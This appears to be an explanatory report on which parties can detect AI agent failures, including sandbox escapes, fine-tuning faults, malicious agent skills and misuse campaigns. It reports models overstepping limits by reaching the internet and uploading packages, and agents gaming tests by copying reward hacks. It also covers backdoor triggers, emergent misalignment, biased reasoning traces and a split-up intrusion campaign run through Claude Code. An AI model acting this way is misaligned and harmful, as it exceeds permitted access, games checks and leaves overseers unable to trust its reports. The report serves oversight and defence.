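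Two safeguards failed at once. The test environment should have kept the models off the internet, and the models should have stopped when they saw signs that they had reached it. The failures were linked, because the mistake that opened the connection also made the instructions false. A model that trusted the instructions had some reason to think anything it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard for such tests.

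But the false instruction doesn't excuse Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model its tool results one at a time, without the history, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original upload only when the text stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

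Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a note from the operator forbidding access stopped the attack every time.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest text, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns. A reminder given only at the start of a 34-hour run may therefore have very little effect by the end. The program around the model can repeat the reminder before every risky step, so this is mainly the integrator's job.

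The integrator can also give the agent a way to quit. In replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding the practice machine gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, so a working quit command might well have prevented that incident. A refund agent similarly needs a way to report that it can't settle a claim, or it may find some other way to close the claim.

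Only Anthropic could have changed the models' training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found a version trained without them much more usable, so it released that version, a choice it now regrets. No customer could have known about this choice, though customers may have encouraged it, since they prefer agents that don't give up.

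Newer models do better than Mythos 5, but not better than all earlier models. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 21% and 22%, which suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. The improvement was clearer in ordinary programming tasks that the models couldn't complete without pushing past the limits of a test environment. Mythos 5 tried to push past them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The figures from the simulated exercise probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly recognised that the situation was simulated.

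### Why one firm in two roles still missed it

In these incidents the foundation developer was also the deployer. Anthropic chose the task, ran the agents, and had every tool call and all the raw reasoning, so no supplier was keeping information from it. It still didn't notice the incidents at the time, and it found the January 2026 Opus 4.6 incident only in August. When Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, a public software library, PyPI's operators removed it within an hour, having seen only the package and the account that posted it.

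Anthropic could find the incidents once it looked. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed some relevant records. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four incidents already known by then and nothing else as serious. A customer couldn't have searched other customers' runs, and probably couldn't have afforded a search this large.

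Live checks would have acted sooner. Anthropic's auto mode, which the tests didn't use, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks blocking that many of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.7's actions would have prevented most of the harm. It has since added monitors that can halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and reports that they reliably catch these cases.

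Other testers have had similar trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving its own agents.

### What each party can watch for

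Access to the raw reasoning helps the foundation developer less than one might expect. In its July account, Anthropic relied on what the models had written and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After replaying the runs and examining the models' internals, it concluded that the models' written reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of leading models is becoming less informative. A developer that sells only the model also doesn't know what each customer wanted, so it could read that the refund agent is "closing claims efficiently" and see nothing wrong.

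The software firm can see the whole run and make the kind of comparison that Arike and colleagues made. For example, it could give a test copy of the agent the same invented claim at the start of a run and again after 300 others. If the answers differ, something other than the claim caused the difference. The firm can also end a run before much history builds up. A refund agent that starts afresh for each claim has few earlier decisions to copy, unless its memory carries them over. An agent that manages a months-long project can't start afresh so easily, so the firm has to rely more on restating the goals, capping spending and scheduling reviews.

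The retailer sees the agent's results and knows what it wanted. Suppose the agent decides 500 claims a week and the staff recheck 20 at random. If 10% of its decisions have become unfair, the sample has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one of them. If only 2% are unfair, the chance is 33% in one week and 80% over four weeks. Rechecking a few claims a week therefore catches serious drift quickly but takes longer to catch slight drift, provided that the staff can recognise an unfair decision.

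The staff also have to judge the claims by the retailer's real aim. If the retailer counts only open claims, an agent that has drifted from settling claims fairly to closing them fast will appear to be improving.

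## Who can find the faults that fine-tuning introduces?

Fine-tuning can introduce a fault into the refund agent before it handles any claims. Suppose the customer-service specialist fine-tunes a model on 20,000 old conversations between shops and their customers. In nearly all of them, the staff believed shoppers who said that a parcel never came, because they had already checked the courier's tracking page. That check doesn't appear in the text, so the model learns to accept any story about a lost parcel. A search of the data for harmful content would find nothing, because every conversation is honest and polite.

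### Why the developer's tests no longer apply

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make example replies more likely, such as the reply that staff gave to a shopper's message. The same weights produce the model's refusals and its caution with tool calls, so these may change too unless the fine-tuner takes steps to protect them.

The foundation developer ran its safety tests on the original weights, but the retailer uses a fine-tuned version. Many of the results may still hold, though nobody can tell which without repeating the tests on that version.

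### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score the answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

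Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten other examples taught it to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and raised the rate to 87.3%, although none of the moderation tools tested flagged those examples.

Both models are long out of date, and newer results on fine-tuning with harmless data are mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on tasks such as school maths and science. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before, one was safer, and the smallest was less safe on average.

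### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their work in January 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to write code with security holes. The tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance suggesting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them.

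The insecure code alone doesn't explain the broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that when Betley's team trained another model on the same code, presented as material for a security course, the misbehaviour largely disappeared. A fine-tuner who checks only the code in a dataset would miss this difference in framing.

The effect is real but less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original team picked its eight main questions after the fact because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and comparing it with a version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly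 more misaligned both times, while three others did so once. The two consistent cases are very large models, so the effect may well be stronger in today's leading models than in the small ones researchers usually test.

The misbehaviour also appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. Stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned. The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. Across different learning schedules, the paper reports no strong runs that were better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

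Stopping early could even leave a model less safe than training it for longer. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the models were generally least safe after the first pass or two through the training data. A fine-tuner therefore can't follow a fixed rule about when to stop, and has to save several versions during training and test each one.

### Models fine-tuned to act as agents

Weaker refusals are more dangerous in an agent. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code. Before and after this training, they tested each model on ordinary tasks and on harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing.

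| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

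Part of what Hahm and colleagues interpret as a loss of safety is a gain in skill. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks than before, but it also completed four times as many. Before fine-tuning, it had rarely refused and had often failed because it was bad at using websites, so restoring its original refusals would not make it safer.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, also found that faults can exist before fine-tuning. Plaut tested 19 open models on 144 simulated jobs, many of them legitimate but risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space. All 19 did poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. Plaut then gave four of them extra safety training, followed by training to be more helpful, and 84% of the safety gain survived. So fine-tuning doesn't always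 undo earlier safety training, and a fault that turns up after fine-tuning may have been in the original model.

Training data can also pass on a fault that nobody can see in it. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 records of agents using tools, most of them written by other AI models. Dixit then ran a version of Anthropic's simulated-company test, in which an agent can leak confidential documents.

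| Training data | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Gemini's records of agents misbehaving, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| The same records with the harmful steps left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit suspects that the tendency is spread through the whole record, perhaps in the choice and order of tools, but the experiment can't show where. General safety benchmarks didn't reveal the problem, because scores fell by similar amounts whichever data the model was trained on. The study used one model and one version of each scenario, and tests for other kinds of scheming found none, so the leaking may be a narrow effect.

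The newest closed models that these studies fine-tuned are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which is a leading model from 2026. The studies are good evidence that fine-tuning can introduce such faults, but little evidence of how often it does so in the best current models.

### Repairs and their side effects

Hahm and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. Their method searches for an opening sentence that makes an agent refuse harmful tasks but still do ordinary ones. The program around the model then starts every answer with that sentence. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by less than two points. The wording matters, since starting every answer with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks but more than halved its success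 on ordinary ones.

An integrator could use this method on a model that someone else fine-tuned. It wouldn't help with the lost parcels, though, because a false claim looks like any other and the agent has no reason to refuse it.

Other repairs must happen during training, so only whoever runs it can make them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking one pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. A fine-tuner can more easily mix safety examples into the data, but when Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell only from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original model's 5.5%.

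Safety training can also make an agent much worse at its job. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), a published safety fine-tuning method cut the small model Qwen3-4B's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to avoid tool calls. The method's inventors had reported little loss, but they had tested it on easier tasks. A repaired refund agent therefore needs another test on ordinary refunds before anyone relies on it.

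### Three ways to fine-tune

Which party can find these faults depends largely on where the fine-tuning happens.

| | Developer's own service | Cloud platform | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the new data? | The fine-tuner, and the developer if it looks | The fine-tuner, and perhaps the cloud company | The fine-tuner |
| Who holds the original safety tests? | The developer | The developer, which probably can't run them on the new model | The developer, which may not know that the new model exists |
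| Who can test the new model? | The developer, the fine-tuner and its customers | The cloud company, the fine-tuner and its customers | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer or the fine-tuner | The cloud company or the fine-tuner | Each holder, for its own copy only |

When fine-tuning happens on the foundation developer's own service, the developer can have the original model, the fine-tuned model, the training data and its own tests in one place. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that gets both models and the data, investigates, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. Among other things, the auditor checks whether a fault stays within one subject or spreads to others.

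OpenAI runs some kind of safety check on fine-tuning jobs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a safety evaluation in the log of one such job. Versions of GPT-4o mini tuned on Alpaca were on average safer than the original, a clear improvement on what Qi and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, after Hahm and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on coding tasks, it carried out harmful tasks more often than before. The data and tests differed, but OpenAI's check may have been better at catching harmful answers than harmful actions.

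A developer's check can also miss a fault that someone has hidden. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request included three "magic words". The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the plain test instructions and to 63.3% of the same instructions with the words added. The developer also can't recognise the lost-parcel fault, because it doesn't know that the shops' staff used to check the tracking page.

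When a model is fine-tuned on a cloud platform, the cloud company's machines do the training. AWS doesn't usually let developers into the accounts where it runs their models, and if that rule also covers fine-tuning, the developer can't run its tests on the fine-tuned model. The cloud company could test it, but may not have the developer's private tests and knows no more than the developer about lost parcels.

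With downloaded weights, the fine-tuner can examine everything except the developer's private tests. It can save versions during training and try repairs that a hosted service might not allow. But a software firm that downloads a finished fine-tune from a public site such as Hugging Face may get neither the training data nor a description of the method, and has to treat the model as untested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses making foundation developers restrict risky modifications and revoke access from firms that break the rules. Developers could enforce this on a hosted service but not on downloaded weights.

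### What a competent fine-tuner would do

The customer-service specialist is the only party certain to know both what it added and what it wanted the model to learn. It could find most of these faults by running the same tests before and after fine-tuning. It needs both results because a poor score afterwards doesn't alone show whether the fine-tuning caused it.

The tests should include harmful requests, hidden instructions and ordinary refunds, all using the finished agent's tools and standing instructions. The specialist also needs tests for its own subject, such as invented lost-parcel claims, including some that the tracking record contradicts. It should choose these tests before it sees any results and keep them out of the training data.

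A test needs enough false claims to show whether fine-tuning has made the model more likely to accept them. Suppose the original model accepts 2% of false claims and the tuned one accepts 5%. In a test with 100 false claims, the difference is about three claims, which could easily be chance. With 1,000, the original would accept about 20 and the tuned model about 50, a difference that is almost certainly not due to chance. The specialist should also test the exact version it plans to ship, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

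Someone also has to read a sample of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to safety questions with a single letter, and an automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The model had become useless for conversation, which is a different fault from being unsafe. Their results also varied with the benchmark and judge, so a careful fine-tuner would use more than one of each.

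The specialist should then give the software firm the results, the version of the original model, a description of the data and any faults it couldn't fix. The software firm can repeat a few of the tests in its finished product, and the retailer can decide, for example, to have staff approve every lost-parcel refund. The record would also be useful after an accident because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned model into its original parts to see who was responsible for what.

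There is little direct evidence of how many fine-tuners do this. The best available clue comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which collected 2,688 public fine-tunes of four small models and checked their descriptions using keywords and an AI judge. Only 147 of the descriptions (5.5%) mentioned any safety aim or measure. For fine-tunes of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 3,353 did (9.7%).

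These numbers could be too low or too high. Some fine-tuners may run tests without mentioning them, and the sample leaves out companies that sell fine-tuned models privately. But a mention of safety doesn't mean that anyone tested the model, and Han and Takahashi even count models whose makers say they removed the refusals on purpose.

Good intentions don't remove the need for testing either. One hobbyist-scale model in the audit, a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained on a dataset about content safety, scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's own version.

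### The European Union's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to the firms that build on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

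Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

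Hardly any fine-tuner will come near the threshold. Training a given model takes computing roughly in proportion to the amount of text used. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples, each 1,000 tokens long, contains 1 million tokens, or one five-millionth of that amount.

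Dixit's fine-tunes used about a thousand examples, and the worst raised the rate of leaking fivefold. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Dixit's results also show that the amount of training is a poor guide to the harm it does. The datasets were about the same size, but the rate of leaking ranged from 7.3% to 24.9%, depending on their contents.

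In the Commission's defence, it didn't design the threshold to find faults. Teaching a model substantially new abilities usually takes a lot of compute, so compute is a reasonable guide to whether someone has in effect made a new model. It is also easy to measure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, although they consider it a poor proxy for harm. A much lower threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of small firms, many of whose models have no faults.

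The paperwork might not reveal the faults anyway. According to the Commission, a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and its new training data. The lost-parcel conversations and Dixit's filtered records would both look harmless in such a document. Providers of models with systemic risk do have to evaluate those models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk, but a small fine-tune would push a model above that number only if it was already very close.

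There is also some doubt about who counts as a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the guidelines don't clearly define a model, so it is uncertain whether anyone has these duties for certain modified models. The Act's separate rules for AI systems may still apply to the finished refund agent.

A rule requiring fine-tuners to compare their models before and after fine-tuning, however little computing they used, would be more likely to catch these faults. The regulator would have to specify the tests and the judges, or a fine-tuner could choose ones that made its model look unchanged. Standard tests wouldn't include false stories about lost parcels, so the specialist would still have to write those.

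## Who can see a failure that spreads across many customers?

Suppose the refund agent with the lost-parcel fault runs in 1,000 shops. Each shop normally pays two wrong refunds a week, and the fault adds one more. If wrong refunds occur at random, a shop that averages two will have three or more in about 32% of ordinary weeks, so the extra one gives its manager no reason to suspect a fault. Across all the shops, the weekly total rises from about 2,000 to about 3,000, whereas chance alone would seldom change it by more than about 90. The software firm that serves the shops could spot the rise within a week if they tell it which refunds were wrong.

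Other failures are hard to see because an attacker has divided a harmful job into parts that each look like ordinary work.

Which party can see more of the failure depends on what the customers share. They may share a model, an add-on, an update, or a workspace where agents read one another's work.

### Misuse campaigns

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group was Chinese state-sponsored and that it attacked roughly 30 targets and got into a handful.

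The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and real security testers ask for the same things. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times sending several requests a second. This sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

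Each target could see at most the intrusion into its own network. Anthropic could connect the intrusions because its service had handled the requests behind all of them. It later analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the patterns across them to update its classifiers.

These cases show what a developer can catch, but not how much it misses. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If a group divided its jobs among three companies' models, each company would see only part of the campaign. If the group ran a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer would see anything, and the targets and their security suppliers would have to detect the attack themselves. If a developer kept no text, nobody could reconstruct the campaign afterward.

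*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the method had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, criminals stole a company's AI access key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. The developer would have seen requests from a legitimate customer's account. The customer was better placed to notice that it hadn't made them, if it checked its usage records.

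### Compromised skills and connectors

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task such as summarising a spreadsheet. The agent follows the instructions using its own permissions, so a malicious skill can steal anything the agent can access. Developers and hobbyists share skills through public marketplaces, including ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw framework.

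In early 2026, attackers uploaded large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Publishing a skill required only one file and an account more than a week old, and ClawHub did not verify identities. A company that installed one of these skills saw a plausible tool with good ratings, which the attackers had inflated, while ClawHub's operator could see hundreds of uploads from one account.

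The marketplace operator could also see copies of the same malicious skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86% of which required the user or agent to install fake supporting software first. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from that collection and was left with only 193 skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also found attackers republishing the same skill under new names and authors. The operator can catch many of these copies by comparing each upload with the skills it has already removed, which no customer can do.

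Yang and colleagues found no scanner at two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites and judged 157 malicious. One actor was responsible for more than half of the 157. When Yang and colleagues reviewed them, they confirmed only 95 as malicious and classed the rest as suspicious, risky or harmless, so even specialists who read a skill closely can disagree about its purpose.

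This is harder still for automatic scanners. The best scanner that any marketplace used missed 4.9% of malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' tests and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 new skills were malicious, it would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 1,760 harmless skills, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. A scanner made by NVIDIA produced warnings against installing nearly 46% of the ClawHub skills it had checked. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

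A scan before publication can also miss what a skill does later. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had added screening. One posed as a financial adviser and fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change them after the scan. Another had many users' agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched. Someone who could see all the payments would have recognized a scheme to manipulate the token's price, but each user would have seen only a small speculative payment.

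Other questions have different answers for different companies, so a marketplace can't settle them. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, found 705 skills that passed all of ClawHub's checks but told agents to do something many companies forbid, such as downloading a script and running it unread. One publisher accounted for 506 of them, and a check of 100 skills found no sign of malice in those that did give such an instruction. A two-person start-up might accept these skills and a bank might not. Taneja and Weber also watched an agent follow 39 skills in a test environment. Only 2 of its 144 commands appeared word for word in the skills' documentation, so even a perfect scan of the text would give only a rough idea of which commands an agent will run. Their company makes a tool that checks commands as agents issue them, so they have an interest in this conclusion,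 but they also report that the tool recognised only about half of the ways they tried to disguise a forbidden command.

Two skills that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. The retailer might install one that reads order notes and another that posts a daily summary to a chat with suppliers, and information about some customers' illnesses would end up in the chat. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) recommends checking all the installed skills together for this reason.

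| Party | What it could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator | Copies of removed skills, bulk uploads, new accounts, the contents of every listing | Content that a skill fetches later, each company's rules, combinations of skills |
| Integrator | The publisher, files and version of each skill in its product, and how the skill behaves across its customers | Skills that customers add themselves |
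| Deployer | Whether the skill's actions fit its own rules, and whether the agent contacts unexpected websites | The same skill's behaviour at other companies |

No one can see the whole market. Each screening service covers its own catalogue, and Liu and colleagues noted in January 2026 that no company selling agents could see all the skills in use. *Scan Before You Install* proposes a common marketplace under a neutral operator. This would put copies of a skill in one place, but catching malicious ones would still depend on scanners. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that advertised security checks.

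These figures are for skills, which customers copy to their own machines. A connector usually runs on its provider's server, so the provider, or someone who has broken into that server, can change what it does for every customer at once. A marketplace that inspected the listing would not see the change. The provider is best placed to notice it, because it has the code and all the customers' calls. The integrator can keep a copy of the connector's published functions and make regular test calls, such as a £1 refund to its own account, to check for changes.

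### Model updates

An update can break many agents without any attacker. Suppose a new version of the model writes refund amounts as "£35.00" instead of "35.00". The software firm's program doesn't recognise the pound sign and leaves the amount blank, so the payment connector refunds the whole order. A shopper who returns a kettle is also refunded for the toaster she bought with it. This starts on the same morning in all 1,000 shops, though none of them changed anything.

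A thousand human clerks would not all start making the same mistake at once, but one flaw can repeat identically in every agent built to the same specification. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, identifies this as a real difference between agents and employees.

Tests by Yang and colleagues give some idea of how much a scanner's performance can depend on its model. They ran Tencent's skill scanner on the same set of skills with two models and graded it from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. It scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. Updating a model to its next version should usually matter less than switching to a rival model. But the scanner's code was the same in both tests, so a marketplace that switched models without repeating the tests could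 have lost most of its protection without seeing an error message.

The software firm can do the most about updates. It can pin the version, or request one fixed release of the model instead of the newest, so that a change arrives only when the firm is ready. But developers retire old versions, and a firm that stays on one misses improvements such as better resistance to hidden instructions. Pinning may also fix only the model and not the classifiers around it, which in Claude Fable 5.1's case can pass a request to an older model.

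Before moving to a new version, the firm can run regression tests, which compare how the old and new versions handle a fixed set of past cases. If an update breaks one refund in 200, a set of 300 randomly chosen claims has about a 78% chance of including at least one that breaks (1 − 0.995^300), and a set of 600 has about a 95% chance. The firm can then switch 20 shops to the new version and compare them with the other 980, which no single retailer can do.

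The foundation developer knows what it changed and when, and it can withdraw a bad update for everyone. It may also see failed tool calls rise across its customers. But no call fails in the example, because the connector pays a valid refund of the wrong amount, which the developer can't distinguish from a correct one.

Notice of an update helps the other parties know when to look for problems. The retailer will find the overpayments in its accounts, but if it doesn't know about the update, it may spend days checking its own staff and settings. The developer notifies the software firm, which has to pass the notice on to the retailer. A firm that runs downloaded weights faces this risk only when it replaces the model.

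### Agents that copy one another

Agents that work in a team can pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each experiment with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

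In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. These results are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
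| An unlabelled cheat and an honest agent's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Agents cheated even without a bad example to follow. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

According to Vaid, agents copy cheats mainly because they treat the "accepted" label as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still high, so agents probably also copy because the record shows them a method that works. This matters for containment, because rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deleting the method from the record would stop the spread.

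The cheating didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

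Most of the experiments used one model and began with a planted cheat, and all the tasks involved programming. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer shouldn't assume that one company's models are immune.

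A retailer could have the same problem. Suppose 50 copies of the refund agent share a record of settled claims, and the software marks any refund under £200 as accepted. One copy gets round the limit by splitting a £300 refund into two payments of £150, which both pass the check, and the others read the record and do the same. A foundation developer that tests one agent at a time would never see this. The software firm runs the shared record, so it can look for the same trick spreading from one copy to the next. It can also follow Vaid's advice and label work as accepted only after it passes a further check that the agents can't see.

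### Agents under one organisation and under several

In that example, one firm governed all the agents and could inspect every one. Reid and colleagues distinguish this arrangement from two others. In the first, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. In the second, agents meet on the open internet with no common rules.

An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can read all the logs, test the whole system and shut it down, but when several organisations are involved, each can do this only for its own agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Both logs show the same order, with no sign of a mistake.

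Sellers' pricing agents may each learn that rivals match price cuts and follow price rises, and stop competing without ever exchanging a message. One seller's log would show sensible decisions, but the marketplace could see prices rise together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, so the study is evidence that the pattern occurs, but not that today's agents cause it.

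A retailer may also move from one arrangement to another without noticing. If a shopper sends her own AI agent to claim a refund, the retailer's agent is dealing with one the retailer doesn't govern. But when Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that companies rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. Much of their analysis therefore concerns failures that have yet to happen.

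### What shared logs and identities would add

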